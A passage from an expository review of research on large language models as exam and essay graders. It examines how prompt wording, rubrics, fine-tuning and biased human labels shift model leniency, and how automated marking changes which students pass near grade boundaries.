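Two other prompts asked for rigour or exactness but did not tell the model to withhold credit. Each moved only two of the 13 tested models out of the usable range. This makes sense because "never give partial credit" is a marking rule, and it conflicts with a rubric that gives points for each part. A model that follows it no longer marks by the same rules as the human graders.

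The obvious remedy is to leave such sentences out. Habibullah and colleagues also nearly eliminated the sentences' effect on five smaller models by fine-tuning the models on human grades.

### Why the same words helped on the other exam

On the machine learning exam, 15 of the 17 open models graded too generously under the neutral prompt. The harsh prompt made ten of the 17 less accurate and seven more accurate.

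Suppose a model's average is $b$ points too high, and the harsh prompt lowers it by $c$ points. The new bias is $b-c$, which is closer to zero than before whenever $c$ is less than $2b$. A model that starts out very generous can therefore lose a lot of marks and still end up closer to the human average. A model with no bias can only get worse. Three models from the machine learning exam show the possibilities:

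| Model | Bias, neutral | Bias, harsh | Average error, neutral | Average error, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.3 | −1.7 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | +3.7 | −3.4 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.2 | −13.1 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Under the harsh instruction, Qwen3-235B's marks fell by about 7 points, which turned it from a generous grader into a strict one. Habibullah and colleagues describe the model as indifferent to the instruction because its average error barely changed. But average error doesn't show direction, and the model's marks went from above the human average to about as far below it.

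The instruction that halved Qwen2.5-72B's error on this exam tripled it on the vision exam, from 3.1 to 9.8. Under the neutral prompt, the model's grades on the vision exam were already almost unbiased, so there was no leniency for the instruction to offset.

The more generous a model was under the neutral prompt, the more the harsh prompt tended to reduce its error. Across 16 models, bias under the neutral prompt correlated at −0.73 with the change in error under the harsh one. The correlation excludes Llama 3.1 8B, which again gave everyone zero.

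But part of that correlation comes from the calculation itself. The change is the harsh error minus the neutral error, so a model with a large neutral error has more room to improve. The published errors under the two prompts are almost unrelated (correlation about −0.1). If they were completely unrelated, the subtraction alone would produce a correlation of about −0.6 between the neutral error and the change. The biases in the table are better evidence that strictness and generosity cancelled out.

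The harsh prompt did not improve every model that had marked too high. GLM-4-9B overcorrected and ended up marking 16.5 points too low.

### From the strict grader's side to the generous grader's

The closed models kept grading under the harsh prompt, so they are more useful for judging whom a model resembles. Four of them also received a lenient prompt. The reference grade is the average of two people's marks, so the sign of a model's bias shows whether the model grades above or below the midpoint between those two people. The table gives the bias, with the average error in brackets.

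| Model and exam | Harsh | Neutral | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, vision | −2.09 (2.75) | −0.82 (1.86) | +0.82 (1.79) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | −1.00 (3.67) | +1.18 (3.40) | +3.46 (4.48) |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, vision | −5.44 (5.75) | −1.78 (3.34) | +4.01 (4.49) |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, machine learning | −7.83 (9.02) | +5.98 (7.53) | +17.80 (17.86) |
| GPT-5.4, vision | −6.81 (6.90) | −4.45 (4.69) | +1.00 (2.69) |
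| GPT-5.4, machine learning | −3.61 (5.11) | −1.95 (4.30) | +7.94 (8.30) |
| GPT-5.5, vision | −4.25 (4.43) | −1.65 (2.43) | +1.13 (2.25) |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | −1.38 (3.70) | +1.23 (3.54) | +5.83 (6.29) |

In every row, the model falls below the midpoint with the harsh prompt and above it with the lenient one. If the rule's other conditions hold, each model would agree more with the stricter grader under the harsh prompt and with the more generous grader under the lenient prompt. The biases are averages over many pairs of graders, so individual pairs could be exceptions.

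A lenient prompt can make a model look accurate merely by offsetting its strictness, as happened with GPT-5.4. Under the neutral prompt, its marks on the vision exam were 4.45 points too low. The lenient prompt raised them by 5.45 points and cut the average error from 4.69 to 2.69. On the machine learning exam, the neutral prompt's marks were only 1.95 points too low, but the lenient prompt raised them by almost 10, and the error nearly doubled. Someone who tested only the vision exam would probably have concluded that the lenient prompt made GPT-5.4 a better grader.

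The vision exam also provides some direct evidence that wording changes which people a model agrees with. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-5.5's marks differed by an average of 3.10 points from those of the first-listed grader in each pair and by 2.51 from those of the second-listed grader. Under the lenient prompt, the differences were 2.59 and 2.62, so the model no longer agreed better with the second group. We would expect this if the first-listed graders were more generous overall, but the paper does not report their averages. The marks are public, so researchers could test this properly by sorting each pair by generosity.

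### Is it easier to make a model strict than lenient?

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Consensus* that strict and lenient roles had very different effects on models' scores. Six fairly small models scored 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5. They averaged 0.754 points below the human average when given the strict role, but only 0.086 above it when given the lenient one.

However, these figures compare the roles with the human graders rather than with the same models under a neutral prompt. The neutral prompt was already a little stricter than the humans. Song and colleagues also tested the roles on summaries of news articles, and the averages for both tasks give a clearer picture:

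| Grader | Korean essays | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Models, neutral prompt | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Models, strict role | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Models, lenient role | 3.57 | 4.23 |

Compared with the neutral prompt, the strict role lowered essay scores by 0.61 and the lenient role raised them by 0.23, so the strict role's effect was about 2.7 times as large. On the summaries, the lenient role had a slightly larger effect than the strict role (0.29 against 0.26). But the "neutral" prompt for the summaries asked for a strict and consistent evaluator, so some of the lenient role's effect may come from dropping the word "strict".

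The wording of the roles might explain the difference on the essays. The strict role's rule was to give 3 or less without specific evidence of quality, while the lenient role's rule was to give at least 3 unless there were obvious flaws. The neutral average was already above 3, so the strict rule probably had more high scores to lower than the lenient rule had low scores to raise. If so, the result reflects these two rules more than a general tendency of models to obey strict instructions more readily than lenient ones.

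The lenient role reduced the root mean squared error between the model's essay scores and the human ones from 0.64 to 0.58, but the rank correlation fell slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48. Song and colleagues suggest that the lower error may be a calibration artefact, because the human scores were already high.

When Song and colleagues paired a strict grader with a lenient one, the strict role had more influence on the joint score. They had two copies of a model read each other's scores and reasons and revise their own scores over four rounds, then averaged the results. The essays averaged 2.90, well below 3.15, the midpoint between the strict and lenient graders' separate averages.

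### More credit for partly correct answers

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) gives the most encouraging result for lenient prompt wording. In the study, six versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude graded 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions. The baseline prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification. The "liberal" prompt allowed credit for valid ideas even when the notation or presentation was imperfect, but did not allow the models to infer missing reasoning.

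The liberal prompt brought all six models closer to the human grades. The average error in the total score fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 18.4 to 13.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even an error of 8.0 points is large, because the human totals spanned only about 30 points.

It's less clear that the models became better at judging mathematics. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, though with 28 students that drop could easily be chance. The correlations for both versions of ChatGPT and for Claude Opus 4.7 changed by no more than 0.03. We would expect this if the liberal prompt mostly raised the marks and left the students in much the same order.

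Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal prompt after seeing that the baseline prompt was too harsh, and they tested both on the same exam. The result is useful to that instructor but isn't an independent test of lenient prompting. One check would be to add the same number of points to every baseline mark. If that reduced the error just as much, the liberal prompt would have done little more than correct the average.

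### Rubrics and expected grades in 27 prompts

Persona prompts are an extreme case, and most teachers are more likely to wonder whether to include the rubric. Before their main test, Corsi and colleagues examined choices of this kind on psychology assignments from the three British universities. They wrote 27 prompts by combining three options for each of three features:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
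| Criteria | None, short grade boundaries, or the full rubric |
| Calibration | None, the expected grade distribution, or the distribution plus a warning about compression |
| Method | Mark directly, judge each criterion first, or choose a degree class first |

The choice of prompt mattered a good deal for Gemini 3 Flash, whose root mean squared error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks out of 100. It mattered less for Claude Opus 4.6 (10.5 to 11.7) and least for GPT-5.4 (8.8 to 9.5).

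The full rubric did not help any of the models on average. Gemini's average error was 1.26 marks larger with the full rubric than with no rubric, and the other two models' errors changed by less than a tenth of a mark. But in the astronomy study by Impey and colleagues, a rubric moved GPT-4's grades closer to the instructor's. This may be because a rubric for short science answers can list the facts that earn points, while a rubric for university essays has to describe qualities such as originality, which leaves more to interpretation.

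Including the expected grade distribution in the prompt, which at Nottingham was 9 per cent Firsts and 50 per cent upper seconds among other grades, reduced the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. It did not make GPT more accurate, and it lowered GPT's marks, which were already too low, by 0.9 on average. A generous department's distribution could bring a model's average close to the department's without improving the model's judgement of any particular essay.

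The warning about compression was an instruction to use the whole scale where the evidence justified it. It did not improve any model on average. Claude's average error grew by 0.21 marks, and Claude's and GPT's marks fell slightly, although all three models were already marking too low. Perhaps the models can't identify which essays deserve the extreme marks, in which case this instruction wouldn't help much.

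No single prompt was best for all three models. Claude did best when it chose a degree class before a mark, while Gemini and GPT did best when they judged each criterion first. The best prompts also did not carry over reliably between universities. Gemini's best prompt overall had no rubric, but its best prompt at Cambridge included the full one. A model's best prompt overall was also its best at a given university in only two of the nine combinations of model and university, and in one case it ranked 18th out of 27.

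Some of this inconsistency is probably noise, because the comparison used only 27 assignments from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham, so a handful of unusual essays could change which prompt came first. No prompt was clearly best everywhere, but the results don't show that each university needs its own.

### Does a reference solution make a model stricter?

A model might notice more omissions when it can compare an answer with a reference solution. Habibullah and colleagues' results for Gemini Flash-Lite fit this idea. On the vision exam, removing the solution moved the model's average score from 1.78 points below the midpoint between the human graders to 3.30 points above it. The lenient prompt had also moved the average from below the midpoint to above it. On the machine learning exam, where Flash-Lite was already too generous with the solution, removing it raised the model's average error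 from 7.53 to 12.46.

A reference solution can also make a model too strict. With one, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B marked the vision exam 7.35 points too low and often criticised students for harmless differences from the solution, such as other variable names. Without the solution, its average error fell from 7.49 to 3.12. On the machine learning exam, however, removing the solution barely changed the error, from 4.57 to 4.73. How a reference solution affects generosity seems to depend on the model and on how many good answers a question allows.

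Removing the list of points for each part hardly affected Flash-Lite's accuracy on the vision exam. Letting the model reason before marking had a larger effect than removing any part of the prompt. It cut the average error from 3.34 to 2.05 and left the model almost unbiased. A change in settings can therefore change how generous a model appears, even when the prompt stays the same.

### Do models apply the criteria separately?

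A rubric with separate criteria gives teachers more control only if the model can treat the criteria separately. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked inside 25 small open models for evidence that they can. They used 75 responses from an English test for Taiwanese college students, which human raters had scored on criteria such as grammar, vocabulary and cohesion.

The researchers took good responses and had another model damage one quality at a time, for example by adding grammar mistakes while keeping the meaning and length about the same. Trained raters checked the results. For each criterion, the researchers then averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between the original and damaged versions to get a "direction". For the two longer writing tasks, these directions were partly distinct, so the models represented grammar and vocabulary somewhat differently.

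The next step was steering, which means changing a model's internal activity along one of these directions while it scores a response. If the model used the criteria separately, steering along the grammar direction should affect the score of a response with damaged grammar more than steering along the vocabulary direction. The matching direction's advantage was only about 2 per cent of the total effect, and it was not detectable in any of the ten comparisons that the researchers could reliably test. This was also true of the seven models that agreed best with the human raters.

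These models seem to rely on something like a general impression of quality, much as a human grader does under the halo effect, so an instruction to be generous about grammar might raise the whole mark. But the study used base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions as chat models have, and it changed their internal activity rather than their prompts. Commercial chat models can be generous on one criterion and not on another, as o1-preview was with the German stories. The steering experiment supports the conclusion that agreement with human scores doesn't prove a model is using the rubric. It is weaker evidence of how a current commercial model would respond to a new rubric.

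### How much of a match could come from wording?

If a model matches a generous grader only in the average mark, the prompt's wording could explain the whole match. When the prompt changed from harsh to lenient, the four closed models' average marks rose by 8 to 27 per cent of the scale on the vision exam and by 7 to 39 per cent on the machine learning exam. The two instructors in Kim and colleagues' study differed by only about 4 per cent of the scale. On the vision exam, the average difference within a pair of human graders was at most 9 per cent.

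Few researchers would vary their prompts this much by accident, and ordinary changes usually have smaller effects. Giving GPT the expected grade distribution moved its marks by less than 1 per cent of the scale. But when two human graders are only a few points apart, even a small change can shift the model from being closer to one to being closer to the other. Many studies use a single prompt, so readers cannot tell whether the model would still be closer to the generous grader with slightly different instructions.

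When a model and a generous grader rank the work similarly, the match is harder to explain by the prompt's wording. On the vision exam, Flash-Lite's marks fell by almost 4 points under the harsh prompt, but its rank correlation with the human average was 0.83, compared with 0.84 under the neutral prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rank correlation was 0.94 under both the neutral and lenient prompts. Kim and colleagues' model agreed better with the generous instructor even on measures that ignore differences in average marks, so a more lenient tone could explain that result only if it also changed the spread of the model's marks.

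## What happens when generous human grades become the standard?

Suppose an instructor gives 9 out of 10 to a proof with a wrong sign in its last line. The instructor may have missed the error, or may have decided that it hardly matters. The instructor may also be rewarding effort or improvement, following the department's usual practice, or avoiding an argument with the student. A model that gives the proof 7 differs from the instructor by two marks in every case, but only in the first case has it clearly detected something the instructor missed.

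Grades can also rise across a whole institution. Harvard College's Office of Undergraduate Education reported in October 2025 that more than 60 per cent of undergraduate grades were As, up from about a quarter two decades earlier. Some of that rise could reflect better work, but whatever the cause, a model that gives mostly As will look accurate when tested against such grades.

Studies that compare models with people rarely record why the people graded as they did. In Jukiewicz's programming study, for example, the teachers gave higher grades on average than all 18 models, but it's impossible to tell from the grades alone whether the teachers overlooked mistakes or chose to forgive them. Two other studies looked more closely at why a model graded lower than people and reached different conclusions.

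### Errors that the graders missed

*Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (Ting and O'Briain, 2025) compared human and model grades in a final-year course on astronomical statistics. Ten students each submitted four homework assignments of about eight coding questions each. The human graders were senior undergraduates who had recently taken the course. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, graded the same work with access to the lecturer's solutions.

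The lenient grading prompt included instructions to start from full marks, give generous partial credit and accept other valid methods. Both models still gave most students lower scores than the human graders did.

Claude and Gemini also separated the students more than the human graders did. When two students' human averages differed by one point, Claude's differed by about 1.6 points on average and Gemini's by about 1.4. The published figures imply that both models spread the students' averages roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as widely as the human graders did, whereas AI graders in most other studies compressed the spread. The gap between human and AI grades was therefore widest for the weaker students. We would expect this if the human graders were missing errors, because weaker students make more of them, or if they were giving weaker students the benefit of the doubt.

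To find out which, Ting and O'Briain compared the errors that the graders and the models recorded for each question. They concluded that the human graders had mostly missed real errors. Claude repeatedly caught mistakes in matrix calculations that made a student's algorithm wrong, and the human graders often missed them. The human graders also deducted different amounts for the same omission by different students. Gemini was less reliable, and sometimes deducted a lot for harmless plotting choices.

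This is the best evidence here that human graders are sometimes generous because they miss mistakes, but it comes from one small class, and the paper doesn't report how often each side was right. Some of the disagreements are also about grading policy rather than fact. In one example, a student used a software package to get the right numerical answers but did not derive the formula. The model gave half marks because the question had asked students to show all their work. Another grader could have noticed the same omission and taken off less.

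### A checklist that the model took literally

*Application of Artificial Intelligence as an Aid for the Correction* (Luordo, Torres Arrese et al., 2025) describes a model that graded a clinical examination strictly for a different reason. In Madrid, 96 medical students saw a simulated patient with chest pain and wrote a clinical report. GPT-4 and three people graded the reports against a 19-point checklist.

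| Grader | Average out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 12.45 |
| Expert 2 | 12.33 |
| Person without medical training | 11.05 |
| GPT-4 | 8.88 |

GPT-4's average was 3.51 points below the experts' combined average. Luordo and colleagues attribute much of this gap to GPT-4 reading the checklist literally. One item on the checklist, which was written for human graders, named two possible diagnoses separated by a slash. The experts understood that either one earned the point, but GPT-4 required both.

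But that item was worth only half a point. The four items that clearly combine several conditions are worth 3.5 points together. Reading them literally could explain the whole gap only if, on all four, GPT-4 gave no credit to nearly every student the experts had credited, so other parts of the set-up must have contributed. The prompt told GPT-4 to be strict and make no assumptions. GPT-4 was also given only one section of the report at a time, so a student who mentioned a symptom under the wrong heading got no credit for it.

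The grader without medical training was not specifically told to be strict, but still averaged 1.34 points less than the experts. Perhaps the experts recognised correct ideas in unfamiliar wording, so some of their apparent generosity may have come from knowing the subject.

Luordo and colleagues offer two more explanations for the high human marks. Graders may become more lenient as they tire, and many follow the rule "when in doubt, favor the student", because the exam is meant to confirm basic competence. They tested neither explanation. Fatigue would be a reason to distrust the marks, but an examiner could defend the rule, and a model could follow it if the prompt included it.

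Human errors can also make grades too low. In *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* (Nogales, Denizon and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked 79 student medical records against a yes/no rubric and agreed with the professors on 85 per cent of items. Three experienced professors reviewed the disagreements and sided with the model on 63.8 per cent of them, which raised its accuracy to 94.6 per cent.

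The published rates imply that in roughly seven out of ten disagreements, the model gave credit that the original graders had withheld. After the review, the share of items that deserved credit rose slightly, so the original grades had been a little too strict.

However, this kind of review is biased in the model's favor. The reviewers checked only disagreements, so they could raise the model's measured accuracy but never lower it, and they missed any mistake the model shared with the original grader. They were also only partly blinded to who had made each decision. A fairer check would also review a random sample of agreements.

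### What agreement with one instructor can establish

A model that agrees closely with a generous instructor can reproduce that instructor's standard on similar work, which is useful if the aim is to replace or assist the instructor. However, closer agreement with the same instructor does not show whether the standard is sound.

Validating against a generous instructor can even make the worse of two models look better. Suppose a careful panel would rank a class exactly as its instructor does but mark everyone half a standard deviation lower. Model A marks at the panel's level, and its marks correlate at 0.80 with both sets of human marks. Model B marks at the instructor's level and correlates at 0.75. If all the spreads are equal, a half-standard-deviation gap between average marks multiplies QWK by 2/(2 + 0.25), or 0.89. Measured against the instructor, Model A's QWK is therefore 0.71, below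 Model B's 0.75.

| Reference grade | QWK of model A | QWK of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Panel | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A study that used only the instructor's grades would choose model B, although model A ranks the students better and applies the panel's standard.

Adding a second grader helps only if the two don't share the same fault. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which concerns ratings of online comments, makes the general point that ratings can be reliable and still biased, because several raters can agree on a biased judgement. It also argues that consistent raters who differ in severity should give the same comment different scores.

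### How high can agreement go?

Random errors in human grades limit how well any model can agree with them. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) calculates this limit for QWK by treating each human score as a true score plus a random error. The "true score" here means the average an essay would get from all possible graders.

Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the reference grades, the share of their variance that comes from true scores. An ideal model that always gave the true score would correlate with the reference grades at

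$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\rho},$$

where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations of the true scores and the reference grades. If the model's average and spread also match those of the reference grades, QWK is about the same as the correlation, so the highest achievable QWK is about $\sqrt{\rho}$.

A model can agree with human grades more closely than two human graders agree with each other, although researchers often treat the QWK between the graders as the limit. If half the variance in each grader's scores is random error, two such graders will correlate at 0.50. Averaging their scores halves the error variance, so the average has a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and an ideal model can correlate with it at $\sqrt{0.67}$, or 0.82. A model with as much random error as one human grader would reach $\sqrt{0.5\times0.67}$,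 or 0.58.

These figures are very close to what Uto found for ELLIPSE, a public collection of essays by learners of English. The QWK between human graders, averaged across six criteria, was 0.50, and the estimated limit was 0.82. On the ASAP school essays, where graders agreed more, the figures were 0.75 and 0.93. A model that exceeds human agreement on ELLIPSE may therefore still be well below the best possible score.

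In a course with one grader, the reference grade is a single mark, so averaging cannot reduce its error. The older studies of university exam marking found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 between pairs of examiners. If both examiners in a pair were equally reliable, the highest achievable QWK against either one would be about 0.69 to 0.85. A model with a QWK of 0.65 might be close to the limit in one department and well short of it in another, and one cannot tell which from a single set of marks.

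Uniform leniency doesn't change this limit, because if every grader in the pool gives five marks too many, the extra marks become part of the "true score". A model can therefore reach the limit only by being equally generous. Uto also warns that the real limit may be lower than the estimate if graders share errors, because averaging doesn't remove them.

A model trained on one instructor's marks could exceed the calculated limit by learning that instructor's habits, such as favoring long introductions. The calculation assumes that errors are random, but the effect of a habit can be predicted from the essay. Very high agreement with a single instructor is therefore not always a good sign.

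### Learning leniency from the labels

When researchers train a model on graded work, the human grades serve as labels, which the model learns to predict. Training usually minimizes the average squared error, which is lowest when the model predicts the average label for each kind of work. If every label is the right mark plus 5 plus some random error, the best prediction is the right mark plus 5. Training on more essays averages out the random errors but does not remove the extra 5 points.

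Uneven leniency causes different errors. If instructors are generous only with weak work, a model trained on their grades will learn to do the same, and the narrower range of grades will seem to come from the model rather than the instructors. If a generous instructor graded all the essays on one topic, the model may learn to give essays on that topic higher marks.

Amorim, Cançado and Veloso studied biased human scores before LLM graders became common, in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* (2018). They used 1,840 Brazilian school essays, each with a score and a written comment from one rater, to train five scoring systems on features such as spelling errors and vocabulary. To find suspect scores, they looked for comments with an unusual amount of subjective language, such as expressions of regret or emphasis, compared with comments on other essays where the human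 and machine scores differed by a similar amount. They then removed the most unusual cases from the training data and retrained the systems.

They tested the result separately against ordinary grades from the same collection and against the scores of three linguists with doctorates, who graded 50 essays with no time limit and broadly agreed. The table gives QWK for the best of the five systems, a small neural network.

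| Share of training essays removed | Ordinary grades | Carefully checked grades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Removing the suspect scores from the training data made the system perform worse when measured against the ordinary grades but better against the careful ones. A smaller training set could explain the decline, but it can't easily explain the improvement. If the suspect scores were biased, reproducing that bias raised the system's score on the ordinary test.

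The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the experiment had only 50 carefully graded essays. Subjective wording is an indirect sign of bias, and Amorim and colleagues found that bias could lower scores as well as raise them. The experiment is therefore more about unreliable grades in general than about generous ones.

### Correcting the labels instead of deleting them

Deleting a generous grader's scores wastes information, because a generous grader may still rank the work well. In *Learning Automated Essay Scoring Models Using Item-Response-Theory-Based Scores*, Uto and Okano (2021) instead corrected the scores before training. They used item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the many-facet Rasch model, to adjust for each grader's severity, and trained the scoring system on the adjusted estimates rather than the raw grades. KAKEN's *2022 Fiscal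 Year Final Research Report*, from Japan's database of publicly funded research, explains that a project on this kind of method was needed because scoring systems perform worse when they learn from grades that depend on who marked each essay.

In a simplified example, a strict grader and a generous grader each mark their own pile of 40 essays, and both mark the same 10 extra essays.

| | Strict grader | Generous grader | Difference |
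|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the 10 shared essays | 58 | 66 | 8 |
| Average on own pile | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Own pile after adjustment | 64 | 66 | 2 |

Both graders marked the shared essays, so the 8-mark difference on those essays is our estimate of how much more generous one grader is than the other. To put both graders on a standard halfway between them, we add 4 to all of the strict grader's marks and subtract 4 from all of the generous grader's. The 2-mark difference that remains between the piles is our estimate of the difference in quality. Forcing the two piles to have the same average would have removed that difference too.

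For each essay that both graders marked, the training label is the average of the two adjusted marks. A model trained on these labels should be less likely to give higher marks to the kinds of essay that the generous grader happened to mark.

Ten shared essays give only a rough estimate. If the gap between the two graders' marks has a standard deviation of 8 across essays, the standard error of the average 8-mark difference is about 2.5 marks. The adjustment also assumes that the generous grader is equally generous with all work. If this grader gave full marks to many essays, subtracting 4 from each can't recover the differences between them.

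The halfway point is also arbitrary. If a trusted examiner would average 57 on the shared essays, both graders are generous, and every adjusted mark is still about 5 too high. Comparing graders on the same essays shows how they differ from one another, but checking whether they are all too lenient requires an outside standard.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the full many-facet Rasch model to ratings of news summaries from an OpenAI project. Fifteen people rated summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems, on four qualities. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. When two people rated the same summary, their agreement (QWK) was only 0.31 to 0.50, partly because many scores were at or near the maximum.

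Correcting for rater severity changed which systems seemed to write the best summaries. By raw averages, a system trained on human-written summaries ranked above one trained with human feedback. A statistical model that left out rater severity reversed those two, and adding severity changed the ranking further, so some of the change came from the statistical method rather than the raters. There was no independent measure of quality to confirm the adjusted ranking.

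The same rater's estimated severity varied from one source of summaries to another, although many of these estimates came from small samples. If instructors vary this way between assignments, a single correction for each instructor won't be enough.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that large testing companies employ many experienced raters, and research has found few large differences in severity among them. In a small group with less training, one or two unusual raters can shift the labels noticeably. University courses mostly resemble the small group, so they have more to gain from correcting for rater severity, but they have fewer scripts marked by more than one rater to estimate the correction from.

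### Whose standard does fine-tuning teach?

Habibullah and colleagues gave five open models further training, known as fine-tuning, on the grades from their computer vision and machine learning exams. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The combined training set had about 3,900 examples, each with one student's answer to one question and the average of two graders' marks. They then tested the models on answers from students whose work was not in the training set.

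| Average difference in marks | Vision exam | Machine learning exam |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two human graders | 2.83 | 5.19 |
| Models before fine-tuning | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| Models fine-tuned only on the other exam | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| Models fine-tuned on both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |

The model figures are averages over the five models, compared with the two graders' average mark. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B marked the vision exam 5.5 points too low and the machine learning exam 9.6 too high. After fine-tuning on both exams, every model's bias was under one point.

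The average of two graders' marks is easier to match than one grader's mark, because some of the graders' errors cancel. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also tested whether each model's marks differed less from the two humans' marks than the humans' marks differed from each other. The models fine-tuned on both exams clearly passed this test in nine of ten combinations of model and exam. They note that "better" here means more reliable, not more correct. If both graders miss the same bug, a model that also misses it gets a perfect score on this test.

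The models learned roughly the standard of the whole grading team at one university. Twenty people graded the vision exam in ten fixed pairs. Because a student's answer doesn't show which pair graded it, a model can't easily copy one pair's generosity and will tend towards the average of all ten. This evens out differences between pairs but keeps any leniency they share.

Habibullah and colleagues trained on the raw averages, without correcting for grader severity. Correcting the vision exam grades would have been difficult because each pair of graders marked only about 57 students, with no overlap between pairs. Even if students were assigned at random, the difference between two pairs' averages would have a standard error of about 1.5 points out of 35, enough to hide moderate differences in generosity. Correcting the machine learning exam grades would be easier because some of its 49 graders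 worked with more than one partner.

Training on one exam also improved grading on the other for every model except Gemma, which was already the most accurate on the machine learning exam. The models may have learned general skills, such as how to use partial credit, or they may have learned how generous this university's graders usually are. Both exams came from the same university, so the results fit either explanation. Testing the models on another university's exam, with that university's grades, would help distinguish them.

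Fine-tuning also makes the learned standard harder to change through the prompt. After fine-tuning, the harsh prompts lost most of their effect, and the lenient prompt added no more than 0.39 points to the average error of every model but one. This is reassuring if the training grades were sound, but if they were too generous, an instructor's later request for stricter marking may have very little effect.

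## Which students gain and which lose when one standard is automated?

A department that replaces several instructors' marking with one model moves every class to a single standard, so some students' marks rise and others' fall. These changes matter most near a cut score, a mark at which the outcome changes, such as the pass mark or the border between two grades.

### A few marks near the border

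Suppose the marks in a large course are normally distributed with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 50. Other graders then mark the same work, and each is stricter or more generous by a fixed number of marks.

| Grader | Average mark | Students who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 marks stricter | 55 | 31% |
| 1 mark stricter | 59 | 18% |
| Original grader | 60 | 16% |
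| 1 mark more generous | 61 | 14% |
| 5 marks more generous | 65 | 7% |

The grader who is five marks stricter nearly doubles the number of failures, and the one who is five marks more generous cuts it by more than half. A five-mark bias isn't unusual for a model. In the British bioscience study by Kay and colleagues, the models' average marks were up to 7.3 higher than the academics'.

For a small bias, the share of students whose result changes is roughly the bias in marks multiplied by the share of students at each mark near the border. About 2.4 per cent of these students are at each mark around 50, so in a course of 500, a one-mark bias changes whether 12 students pass. About 4 per cent are at each mark around 60, so the same bias would move 20 students across a grade border there. Yet most researchers would consider a model accurate if its average bias were one mark in 100.

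### Two instructors, one model

Suppose the strict grader (average 55) and the generous one (average 65) each teach a class of 100, and the two classes do equally good work. The strict grader fails 31 students and the generous one fails 7. If a model that averages 60 grades both classes instead, 16 students fail in each. About 15 students in the strict grader's class would now pass instead of failing, and about 9 in the generous grader's class would now fail.

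More students gain than lose, even though the model's standard is exactly halfway between the two instructors'. On the model's scale, the students who gain have marks from 50 to 55 and those who lose have marks from 45 to 50, and more students are in the higher range.

Whether the nine have a fair complaint depends on why their instructor was generous. If the instructor overlooked errors, these students passed with work that would have failed in the other class. If the instructor told the class that valid ideas would earn credit despite errors in presentation, the students could reasonably object to a model that applied a different rule.

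A model as generous as the generous instructor would pass 24 more students in the strict class. This change would probably meet little resistance, since no student's recorded result would be worse. A model as strict as the strict instructor would instead fail 24 more students in the generous class.

### Weak and strong students in the same class

Compression raises low marks and lowers high marks within the same class. Suppose a model ranks the students exactly as the instructor does and has the same average of 60, but its standard deviation is 5 instead of 10, near the low end of what Corsi and colleagues found. The failure rate and the share of students with 70 or more both fall from 16 to 2 per cent. In a class of 100, about 14 students gain a pass and 14 lose a top grade, even though the average bias is zero.

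The students who gain may not benefit in the long run. Departments often learn from failing marks which students need help, and a model that gives nearly everyone a mark in the 50s or 60s removes that signal.

Differences in ranking can also change who fails, even when the failure rate stays the same. If the model's marks have the same average and spread as the instructor's but correlate with them at 0.7, both fail 16 students in 100, but only about half of the students the model fails are ones the instructor would have failed. Another human grader might agree with the instructor no more closely, since 0.7 is near the top of the range that one older study found for pairs of university examiners.

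### Penalties for a way of writing

A bias against one group can be hard to see in a class average. Suppose a model marks most students as the instructor would, but gives a tenth of the class five marks fewer because of how they write, although their work is otherwise as good as everyone else's. The class average falls by only half a mark, but the failure rate in that group rises from 16 to 31 per cent.

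To look for penalties of this kind, Jadhav and colleagues reworded correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each on mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essays. They rewrote each answer from standard academic English into three versions, one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, and tried to keep the content the same. Two older open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored every version from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English.

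The reworded essays nevertheless lost points:

| Version of the essay | Average loss, Llama | Average loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of twelve results was significant: Qwen scored mathematics answers with non-native phrasing 0.40 points lower.

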